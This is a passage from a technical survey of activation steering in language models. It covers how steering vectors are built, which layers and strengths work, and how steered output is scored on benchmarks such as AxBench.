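Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A researcher can make a steering vector by applying it to the differences between paired prompts. In the example with equal lengths, the differences were (4, 0, −2) and (4, 0, 2). If variation is measured from zero, it is greatest along the first number, so the first component is the Paris direction. The component's sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to check whether the vector pushes towards Paris or away from it.

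Standard software subtracts the average before it looks for variation, which here removes Paris, the concept we want. The average difference is (4, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 2), so the first component is formality.

Robertson and colleagues tested whether they could use the way a concept's direction varies between questions. For eight concepts, they averaged the differences for each question, subtracted the overall average and took the main direction of what was left. This direction was almost perpendicular to the ordinary steering vector, with cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.12. The steering score fell by 18.8 points on average, while the text became more coherent, presumably because the vector no longer induced the concept.

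### Training the vector

Researchers can also build a vector by gradient descent, without the subtraction. They start with some vector, add it to the model's activations while the model processes texts that express the concept, and adjust each of the vector's numbers in many small steps so that the model assigns those texts a higher probability. Subramani and colleagues trained vectors this way in 2022, and each one made the model reproduce a particular sentence almost perfectly.

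That success is a reason for caution, since an arbitrary sentence isn't a concept. Training finds a vector that produces the desired text, whether or not the model has anything that corresponds to it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and do less harm to the text, and sees no reason to think of differences of means as more natural. That may be reason enough to use a trained vector if the goal is only to put the farmer in Paris. But a trained vector is weaker evidence that the model already had a direction for Paris, because training can exploit any pathway that leads to the right words, just as it can when researchers train a direction for patching. Training doesn't remove the contamination either. If all the training texts about Paris are breathless travel writing, the vector will also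 steer the model toward that style.

### Features and neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers train it on ordinary text without specifying which concepts to find. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has a fixed vector, and researchers work out afterwards what it represents by looking at the texts that activate it. To steer, they add the feature's vector to the model's activations, generally after scaling it to length 1, as *The Eiffel Tower Llama* explains.

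The best-known demonstration is from May 2024, when Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Almost all of its responses mentioned the bridge, and some even described the model as the bridge itself. According to *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the features in this research responded to their subjects across languages and modalities, which suggests that they represented more than particular words.

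But a feature that responds to a concept may not produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that detect patterns in the input from features that drive the output, and finds that one feature rarely does both. The first kind is more common in early layers and the second in later ones. A researcher who picks the feature that activates most on texts about Paris may therefore get a good detector and a poor steering vector. The paper proposes testing whether turning up a feature raises the probability of the words its vector points to. This test takes one run of the model per feature and does select features that steer. But it also favors features that promote particular words, which is one of the effects a test for insertion has to rule out. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders.

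The newest approach takes steering vectors directly from the model's weights, so it doesn't need a dictionary. An MLP neuron computes a number from the current activation and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. In effect, the neuron is a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts, and a researcher can add the same vector in any context. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in models with downloadable weights in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and readouts of what their vectors contribute. The vectors steered about as well as those from trained methods, although finding them required no training or labelled examples.

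Researchers had long avoided using single neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled, and its vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. This neuron takes effect only when its activation is negative, so injecting its stored vector unchanged would push the model *away* from "John".

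A neuron like this is easy to interpret, but it's hard to say that it represents a concept, because the evangelist and the piece of software share only a name. A similar "Paris" neuron might work equally well for the capital of France, the town in Texas and Paris Hilton.

### The end of the prompt or the answer

A researcher who builds the vector from recorded activations also has to choose which tokens to record them at. Suppose one instruction tells the model to bring up Paris and another tells it not to. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and the question but hasn't generated any of the answer, so the difference between the two sets of activations reflects the instruction and whatever the model has prepared in response. If the researcher instead averages activations over the tokens of the answer, the difference also reflects what the model wrote, such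 as mentions of the Seine and the boulevards, and perhaps a more flowery style.

Robertson and colleagues compared vectors built from the model's answers with vectors built from the end of the prompt, for 20 concepts in three models. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposed instructions and 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer. The vectors from the answers steered better, which makes sense because steering adds the vector while the model is writing an answer. But the differences at the end of the prompt were better at predicting which layers to steer, because steering tended to work in the layers where those differences agreed most with one another.

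The two sets of activations often picked out different layers. In 21 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, the correlation between their layer-by-layer agreement was below 0.2. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, it was slightly negative, and choosing layers by the activations at the end of the prompt excluded the two best layers and lowered the score by 9 points.

### Which concepts are cheap to steer

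Robertson and colleagues use "cheap" to mean that a search over layers and strengths soon finds a setting that works. For each setting, an LLM judge gave one score out of 100 for how strongly the concept appeared and another for how coherent the text was, and the researchers averaged the two. On average, the search needed 13.7 attempts to come within 5 per cent of its best result, or 8.2 if it tried only the 15 layers where the differences at the end of the prompt agreed most. They conclude that many apparent failures of steering result from too little searching, since a single vector would have worked at another layer or strength.

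The best scores they found still vary widely:

| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Hedging | 89.1 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| Cryptographic | 82.8 | 90.0 | 83.5 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 61.4 | 81.9 | 66.1 |
| Evil | 55.3 | 79.8 | 59.9 |

These scores make weak results look better than they are. A model that doesn't express the concept at all but writes perfectly coherent answers gets (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, so the 55.3 for evil is only 5.3 points above that. An assistant model probably sounds professional without steering, so its high score for that concept may not be due to steering alone.

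Robertson and colleagues explain the variation with a ratio that they call granularity:

granularity = similarity of differences for the same question / similarity of all differences

A high ratio means that the instructions produce similar directions for any one question, but that the direction changes from question to question. Mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe may require a different change from mentioning it in a proof, and a single vector can only approximate both. Across the 60 combinations, the correlation between granularity and the best score was −0.46. The paper describes broad, abstract concepts as easy to steer and specific ones as hard, so Paris is probably a hard concept to steer.

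The correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though, and there are exceptions, such as cryptography, a specific topic that steers well, and evil, an abstract one that steers badly. The ratio can also be misleadingly low. If the five instruction pairs point in different directions, the similarity within a question falls and the concept looks less granular, even if nothing about it is stable. Hallucination has the lowest granularity of all 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, and two of its five instruction pairs point in a different direction from the rest.

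The reported scores are also probably a little too high, because the same 100 questions were used both to choose the best setting and to score it. Someone testing a Paris vector could make the same mistake by trying 50 settings on the goat story and reporting only the one in which the farmer got to Paris.

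## Where the vector is added and how strongly

The effect of an injection depends on the layer, the tokens and the strength as well as the vector. With different settings, the same Paris vector can leave the goat story unchanged, move it to Paris or turn it into gibberish. A comparison of two models is therefore of little use if the injection was much stronger in one than in the other.

### The layer

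In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa tested a vector meant to turn answers about London into "Paris" at different layers. At layer 22 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B, the vector made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". It had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer, where many researchers steer by default. In a small OLMo model, steering likewise worked at layer 13 of 16 but failed at layer 8.

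A simple classifier could identify the answer from Gemma's activations with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. Billa attributes the difference in steering's effect between layers to the projection onto the output scores. To find suitable layers without steering, Billa applied the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer and counted how often the top-scoring word was correct. For four of five kinds of task, steering at the layer with the highest count gave at least 99.7 per cent of the best available effect. The exception was geography, where the count was highest at layer 25 but steering there had only 0.1 per cent of the effect it had at layer 22.

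The layer that best promotes the word "Paris" may not be the best layer for inserting the concept. When a vector is added near the end of the model, few layers remain for working out what follows from the concept, such as what number a farmer in Paris should call for an ambulance. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered personality traits instead in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, and their best layers were earlier: layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The two experiments used different concepts, vectors and measures, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in best layer.

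### The tokens

A researcher can add the vector to every token of the prompt, to only the last prompt token, or to each token as the model generates it.

The choice also matters because activations at different tokens have different norms. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation three quarters of the way through seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of the norms was 11 per cent of their average for tokens the model wrote, but 479 per cent for all prompt tokens. The first token of a prompt can have an enormous norm in Llama and Qwen models, so a vector that redirects an ordinary activation may hardly affect the activation at that token. An average norm that includes first tokens is therefore a poor basis for choosing how strongly to steer the other tokens.

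### Strength as a share of the norm

Researchers usually report strength as the raw number α, which means little without the length of the vector and the norm of the activation. Yu and colleagues found that even vectors for the same contrast in the same model can differ in length, depending on how strongly the model preferred one answer in the questions used to build them. Giving these vectors the same length removed much of the difference in how strongly they steered.

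The remedy is to scale the vector to length 1 and express the strength as a fraction c of the activation's norm:

h′ = h + c‖h‖v

Suppose the activation has norm 100 and we add a perpendicular Paris vector of length 50, so that c = 0.5. By Pythagoras, the new norm is

√(100² + 50²) = 111.8

and the activation has turned towards Paris by the angle whose tangent is 50/100, which is 26.6 degrees.

The original activation is still there in full. But the parts of a later layer don't read the sum as it stands, because the model first rescales it to a standard length. If that length is 100, everything shrinks by a factor of 100/111.8, leaving 89.4 units of the original content beside 44.7 units of Paris. Stronger injections leave less:

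| Relative strength c | Norm after adding | Turn | Original content after rescaling | Paris after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111.8 | 26.6° | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| 1 | 141.4 | 45.0° | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 223.6 | 63.4° | 44.7 | 89.4 |
| 10 | 1,005 | 84.3° | 10.0 | 99.5 |

At a strength of 10, the prompt's content (the farmer, the goat and the snowstorm) together accounts for only a tenth of the standard length. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that as the strength grows without limit, the logits approach those that the output matrix gives for the rescaled steering vector alone. In that limit, the logits don't depend on the prompt, so a story about a goat and a letter to a dentist would get the same next word.

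### Angle and norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its norm. To separate the two, Aparin and Gaintseva first tested which one carries the concept by training simple classifiers on whole activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. For positive versus negative film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracies were 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. Across all seven models and four datasets, which covered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, discarding the norm barely reduced accuracy.

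They then steered by rotating each activation until its cosine similarity with the concept's direction reached a chosen target, and separately scaled its norm. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the intended behaviour, and the perplexity of ordinary text relative to the unsteered model.

| Target cosine | Behaviour, norm unchanged | Behaviour, norm up 20% | Perplexity, norm unchanged | Perplexity, norm up 20% |
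|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +6.0 | +6.0 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | +7.3 | 8.0 times | 6.2 times |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | +4.8 | 152 times | 84 times |

The angle has a much larger effect than the norm. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 added about one point to the behaviour score and made perplexity about four times worse. At the largest angle, the longer activations reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, which Aparin and Gaintseva take as evidence that the norm controls stability. The norm does help, but a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly damaged.

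Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation with a larger norm has more room for information besides the concept. I doubt this, because the next layer rescales its input, which removes any difference in norm. A larger norm does make the later layers' additions to the residual stream relatively smaller, which may help if those layers respond badly to an unusual direction. The norm also mattered much less when Aparin and Gaintseva added one fixed vector to every token. Restoring each activation's original norm afterwards barely changed the results.

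### An apparent effect of model size

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen show how these settings can create a finding that isn't there. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To measure the effect of the Paris vector, they gave each model six neutral prompts, such as "My favourite … is", and calculated

margin = log p(Paris words) − log p(Tokyo words)

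where the Paris words were "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French". A concept passed if its own vector raised the margin, the vector for the comparison concept reversed the effect, and random vectors did neither. The Tokyo comparison is important because a vector that merely made the model talk about capital cities would favour both sets of words.

They first tried a simpler procedure without these controls, adding the raw difference of means at a fixed layer and strength and recording the probability of the target's first token. In five Qwen3 models, the effect grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the raw vector's length varied between 12 and 27 per cent of the activation's norm, so the models were steered by different relative amounts, and the trend doesn't show by itself that steerability emerges with scale.

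The dose didn't rise steadily with model size, so it can't explain the trend alone. Wu, Zhao and Chen attribute the trend to the combination of raw units, the first-token measure, and the fixed layer and strength, and report that correcting any one of these removes it. Their breakdown supports this most directly for the measure, because it used the margin instead of the first-token measure throughout. When only the measure was changed, the effect still rose by 0.22 per doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.62. The interval barely includes zero, so the trend was no longer statistically significant but may not have disappeared.

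As strength relative to the norm increased, the effect on the margin rose, peaked at a low or intermediate strength that differed between models, and then fell as the injection degraded the model's predictions. Any single strength will therefore be near the peak for some models and well past it for others.

The choice of layer and strength affected the share of concepts that passed. For the fixed setting, Wu, Zhao and Chen added the vector two thirds of the way through the model at a relative strength of 1. For the held-out setting, they tried 15 combinations of layer and strength, chose the best on three quarters of the concepts and scored it on the remaining quarter. They repeated this until they had scored every concept.

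| Qwen3 model | Fixed setting | Held-out setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Judging by the fixed setting alone, steering tends to fail in larger models, but it worked in all five with the held-out setting. The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the held-out analysis also used more concepts (24 instead of 8). Size may still matter. The average effect rose by 0.31 per doubling in model size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73, and ruling out a rise that large would take three to four times as many concepts or models. The average effect was also clearly positive in the five models with 24 billion parameters or more.

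In every Qwen3 model, steering worked best when the vector was added about 80 per cent of the way through the layers, but this was the deepest layer searched. A separate test on four models included layers up to 90 per cent of the way through and also found the strongest effects in late layers. As with Billa's results, a measure based on particular words may favour late layers.

In Qwen3-8B, Wu, Zhao and Chen found average effects of 20.4 for objects, 14.6 for cities and 7.5 for abstractions, whereas Robertson and colleagues found broad, abstract concepts easier to steer than specific ones. The choice of measure may also explain this conflict. Paris has distinctive words like "Eiffel" that a margin can pick up, but Robertson and colleagues used an LLM judge to score whole answers. Paris could well be easy to steer when measured by the margin and hard when scored by the judge.

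### Steering as a change in prior odds

Bigelow and colleagues offer a theory of how the effect should depend on strength. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as the belief that it should answer as a psychopath would. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions add up:

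log odds = b + aα + e(N)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of one unit of strength α, and e(N) is the evidence from N examples, which grows more slowly than N.

Suppose a model would set 1 per cent of its stories in Paris, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each unit of strength multiplies the odds by 10. The probabilities at strengths 0 to 4 are then about 1, 9, 50, 91 and 99 per cent. Each unit adds the same amount to the log odds, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, so a small difference in strength can look like a sudden switch. The theory also predicts that a model that has seen more examples needs less steering.

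To test this, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements from five datasets, three on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism and two on nihilistic views. They varied the steering strength and put up to 128 examples in the prompt, then fitted the formula to results from only some of the strengths. Its predictions for the other strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 for two other small models and Llama-3.1-70B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

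This is an impressive fit for a formula with four fitted numbers, but the test was fairly easy. Most held-out strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, each data point was an average over 100 prompts, and the analysis left out the largest strengths. The vector must have had some effect that depended on the statement. Adding a fixed bonus to one answer's logit would also produce an S-shaped curve, but "Yes" matched the trait for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a fixed bonus for "Yes" would have helped on one half and hurt on the other.

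The theory doesn't hold everywhere. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, which could mean that the model has no linear representation of these traits or that the vectors were poor. A more direct problem is that the vector from Yu and colleagues favoured whichever answer the model already preferred. Under the theory, steering should shift the odds of the correct answer by a constant amount, and so favour the correct answer on every question.

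Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar S-shaped curve from a simplified model in which every concept is a separate set of words and training has worked perfectly. They also steered eleven real models and had an LLM judge check the text for concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but some weren't because at certain strengths the most likely next token became a dash or a full stop.

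### From obsession to garbled text

Individual words behave differently from the concept as a whole. In the simplified model, most words associated with the concept become more likely as the strength increases, reach a peak and then decline, while a few keep rising and dominate the output. The eleven real models showed the same pattern. With a Paris vector, we expect a moderate strength to produce mentions of cafés, boulevards and the Seine, and a very high strength to produce little besides the word "Paris".

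In one example, Wu, Zhao and Chen asked Llama-3.1-8B for a short everyday story. Without steering, the model writes about a woman called Emily who drinks her morning coffee and looks out at her garden. With the Paris vector at a relative strength of 0.2, she looks out at a "charming Parisian street" as the sun rises over the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, the output is "Parisian Parisian Parisian", followed by "Paris France" over and over.

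The lowest strength in the audit's held-out search was 0.25, and its fixed setting was 1, almost three times the strength that made the example about Emily's morning incoherent. That example comes from a different model, but it suggests that a concept could pass the margin test at a strength too high for ordinary prose. A good margin should therefore be accompanied by a fluency check on text generated at the same setting.

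Steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text long before its output becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the average prediction error rises with the square of the strength when the strength is small, so doubling a weak injection quadruples the added error. In real models, the error also rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at extreme strengths, where the output hardly depends on the prompt. Turner and colleagues found that a wedding vector improved predictions of sentences about weddings, which is consistent with a higher average error because most text isn't about weddings.

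A collapsed model can also look successfully steered on a yes-or-no test. Bigelow and colleagues found that, at very high strengths, the probability of the answer matching the trait converged to 50 per cent, even after many examples. If the unsteered model expresses a trait such as psychopathy 1 per cent of the time, this collapse would look like a fiftyfold increase in the trait. An experimenter can detect the problem by trying several strengths, because the probability should keep rising towards 100 per cent if the steering is working.

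### Adapting the strength to the input

If activations differ in norm and in how far they already point towards the concept, a single strength will be too weak for some and too strong for others. One solution is to fix the final angle instead. Aparin and Gaintseva derive the length of vector to add:

length = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − k²) / √(1 − γ²) − k)

where k is the activation's present cosine similarity with the concept's direction and γ is the target. For the activation of norm 100 in the earlier example, k was 0, and adding 50 brought the cosine to 0.447. An activation of the same norm that starts at 0.2 needs only 29 to reach the same angle.

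Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, base the limit on natural activations. They record activations from prompts where the model shows the target behaviour, reduce the number of dimensions, and draw a boundary that contains 95 per cent of the activations. At each layer and token, they add as much of the vector as they can while keeping the result inside that boundary. If adding the vector never brings the activation inside, they stop at the point closest to the boundary. An activation just inside the boundary therefore gets a smaller push than one far away.

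Vogels and colleagues compared the adaptive method with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 on three open-ended tasks. A score of 1 meant that steering corrected every answer that lacked the behaviour. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the adaptive method averaged 0.56, against 0.26 and 0.15 for the fixed strengths, with slightly higher perplexity (3.7 against 3.2 and 3.3). But on the refusal task in Gemma-2-2B, a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.93, against 0.92 for the adaptive method, and had lower perplexity. The adaptive method's main advantage seems to be that it works reasonably well on different tasks without separate tuning. Since they tried only two fixed strengths, the experiment doesn't show that it would beat a fixed strength chosen for each task.

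Adapting the strength doesn't by itself prevent collapse. MERA, an earlier method, pushes each activation up to a set position along the vector, unless it is already there, but doesn't check whether the result resembles a natural activation. On the same refusal task, it used more than twice the average strength of the newer method, scored 0.01 and raised perplexity to 18.1. One of its answers began normally, then broke down into fragments of "amphetamines" and repetitions of the word "here".

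## Measuring whether the concept appears in the output

To compare vectors, layers or strengths, researchers have to score the steered text, and their choice of metric can determine the result.

### Counting words and predicting them

Keyword counts are the easiest measure to use. For their wedding vector, Turner and colleagues counted nine words: wedding, weddings, wed, marry, married, marriage, bride, groom and honeymoon. Anyone can repeat such a count and get the same answer. But it misses a wedding scene that mentions only a white dress and a bouquet, and it wrongly includes "groom" when the word means brushing an animal. The researcher also has to fix the list before looking at any steered text, because adding words that turn up often in that text would bias the count upward.

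Researchers can measure the margin between Paris words and Tokyo words without generating any text, but it covers only the next token and can't show whether the story still makes sense. As with patching, the margin can also rise just because the comparison words became less likely, so researchers should also report both probabilities.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether the vector helped GPT-2 XL predict human-written text about weddings. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of the nine words, split them into sentences and compared the model's perplexity with and without the vector. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to each token. If the vector made every token 10 per cent more likely, perplexity would fall by about 9 per cent. With the vector, perplexity fell on sentences about weddings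 and stayed about the same on unrelated ones.

This 2023 test has an advantage over counting because it penalises a model for assigning high probability to "wedding" everywhere. Most words in a real sentence about a wedding are ordinary words, so such a model would predict the sentence badly. The disadvantage is that the model never has to continue its own steered output, which is where stories tend to break down. The improvement could also come from a small number of words. Turner and colleagues found that the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings, as we would expect if the vector carried the concept, but also if it only made certain words more likely. Leaving the nine words out of the calculation would make the test harder to pass, though raising the probability of "bouquet" could still be enough.

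### AxBench

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 to compare many steering methods on one scale, and many later studies have adopted its scoring. AxBench's 500 concepts are short descriptions taken from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They include fishing, dog training and islands, as well as programming code and punctuation marks.

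For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each answer. The model to be steered wrote another 72 answers without the concept. Each method could learn from these 144 examples. Wu and colleagues then gave the steered model ten new assistant-style instructions per concept and let it write up to 128 tokens at each of 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five for the final score.

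An LLM judge rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions, each in a separate prompt: whether the concept is present, whether the answer is related to the instruction, and whether the English is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 gets

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 3/2 = 1.5

where an ordinary average would give 1.67. With ratings of 2, 0 and 2, the formula would divide by zero, so AxBench sets the score to 0. An ordinary average would give 1.33, which would let a method make up for a missing concept with good prose. (The average that Robertson and colleagues used has this problem.)

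Suppose we ask for the goat story and count the words "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French". Plausible ratings for four endings would be:

| Ending | Listed word? | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer finds the goat in a barn | No | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Paris Paris of the Paris" | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The goat trots past the Eiffel Tower on its mountain pasture | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
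| The farmer finds the goat on a quay beside the Seine | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The harmonic mean correctly rejects the repeated word and accepts the quay, both of which the keyword count gets wrong. But it can't distinguish between the last two endings, because the concept judge is instructed to ignore logical coherence, so an Eiffel Tower on an alpine meadow can get full marks. AxBench therefore measures whether a concept appears in readable text on the requested subject, which is less than most people would mean by inserting it.

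Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting, where they put an instruction to bring up the concept, written by another language model, before the user's request. They also compared it with finetuning the whole model, training small added weights (LoRA) and training small edits to the model's internal states (LoReFT). The table gives averages over two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection score measures how well each method recognises text containing the concept, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

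| Method | Detection | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning, LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Finetuning, whole model (2B only) | – | 0.676 |
| Finetuning, LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
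| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored much higher than the other methods. Difference of means averaged 0.239. Since an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, at most 24 per cent of its answers scored above zero. In at least 76 per cent, the concept was missing, the answer was off the subject or the English was broken. Stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, the concept rating also fell once the strength passed a certain point.

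The linear classifier's direction was almost as good at detection as difference of means but steered less than half as well. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, instead of choosing by the feature's label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

The comparison should also have included the unsteered model, because some of these concepts appear without steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.15 and 0.17 for three unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts. The judge was different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the lowest scores in the table may be no better than an unsteered model's.

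### How far to trust the judges

Wu and colleagues checked their judge by having five people rate 30 steered answers each. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, and people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. But a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation, so neither the judge nor a single person can reliably rate a single answer. Averages over thousands of answers can still be accurate if the errors are random, but they will be misleading if the judge makes the same kind of error repeatedly, such as giving full marks wherever the word "Paris" appears.

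In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues ran a larger study in which 23 people rated 296 answers covering ten concepts. The answers came from an unsteered model and four steering methods, including Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which Xenos and colleagues developed. CCS starts from a difference of averages and keeps only the part that lies along directions where the target concept varies more than other concepts do. The raters didn't know which method had produced each answer. They rated its fluency first, then saw the instruction and rated its relevance, and saw the concept only at the end. They couldn't go back, so knowing the concept couldn't affect their fluency ratings.

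The human and LLM ratings put the five methods in the same order, with CCS well ahead of the others. On individual answers they agreed much less:

| Rating | Raters gave the same score | Correlation of human and LLM ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.19 |
| Relevance to the instruction | 67.4% | 0.55 |
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.55 |

The 71.1 per cent agreement on fluency is less impressive than it seems, because people gave 77 per cent of answers the top rating, and two raters who each did that at random would agree at least 62 per cent of the time. The judge was stricter and gave 175 of the 296 answers a 1. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to this difference in standards and to the small spread of the human ratings, which is plausible. The difference still affects the total, because lowering fluency from 2 to 1 takes half a point off an otherwise perfect answer.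 CCS nevertheless scored 1.01 with both people and the judge. If the judge was also stricter about the fluency of CCS, it probably gave higher scores than people did on other ratings, and the exact match is partly luck.

Raters agreed least on the concept rating, which matters most here. Only 94 answers had more than one rater, so the agreement figure of 54.8 per cent is imprecise, but it suggests that "somewhat present" and "fully incorporated" mean different things to different people.

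Without guidance, the human raters marked down concepts that didn't belong in the answer, so Xenos and colleagues told them to ignore whether the concept fitted. This makes sense for testing a method that inserts unrelated concepts, such as dog training in a recipe, but it means that the human ratings, like the judge's, don't show whether the model used the concept sensibly. The judge's prompt also varies between papers, so the same output can get different scores. Yang and colleagues give a 2 for a concept that is clearly and effectively incorporated, while Xenos and colleagues also ask for "more natural integration".

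For some concepts, such as punctuation, successful steering is hard to distinguish from a broken model, because either might produce a page full of stray commas. A fluency judge will mark that page down, so choosing the strength with the best overall score may favour a setting where the vector does nothing. Counting commas doesn't solve the problem, because a model that writes nothing but commas would get the highest count. Xenos and colleagues sensibly left out concepts about punctuation and function words for this reason, so their study doesn't measure how well the judge handles such concepts in the full benchmark.

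### How choosing the best strength inflates a score

Suppose a vector does nothing, but one answer in ten happens to mention the concept and scores 1.5, and the rest score 0. The true average is 0.15, close to what Xenos and colleagues measured without steering. If we test 14 strengths on only five instructions each, some will do well by chance. If the results at different strengths are independent, the best strength will score about 0.54 on average, so reporting only that one would make the vector appear to more than triple the score. With ten instructions per strength, the best would still score about 0.42 on average.

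Scoring the chosen strength on new instructions, as AxBench does, removes this error because the expected score on those is 0.15 again. Prompting still scored higher than steering in AxBench, even though steering had the advantage of 14 attempts at each concept and a judge to pick among them, while prompting had one attempt.

Xenos and colleagues chose the highest-scoring strength for each concept without holding out prompts for that step, so their AxBench scores probably include some of this inflation. They used the same 11 candidate strengths for all the methods that add a vector, but CCS also had two settings that could vary by concept. In Gemma-2-9B, CCS scored 0.84 with those two settings tuned and 0.70 with both fixed for all concepts. The best older method scored 0.53, so CCS still scored higher without the extra tuning, but by a smaller margin.

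### Steering and prompting since AxBench

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly rebuts the poor result for sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features had poor labels, so they relabelled them using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature that is active on most posts tagged "baseball" and few others gets the label "baseball". They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA but remained below prompting.

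Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength for each feature by cross-validation on 20 instructions, which avoids the inflation described above. They say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing one for each concept. The better labels therefore more likely explain the improvement. The selection of concepts may matter too. AxBench fixes the concept and tests whether a method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched a large number of features and tags for pairs likely to work. Their result shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to steer toward Paris and finds no good feature for it.

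The AxBench score for the vector trained only to steer was also misleadingly low, at 0.001 for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B in Wu and colleagues' tests. When Yang and colleagues trained this type of vector for the same layer and model, it raised the concept rating by 0.71, compared with 0.31 for difference of means. The two groups used different training examples and settings, so a single benchmark score can't establish that a class of methods fails.

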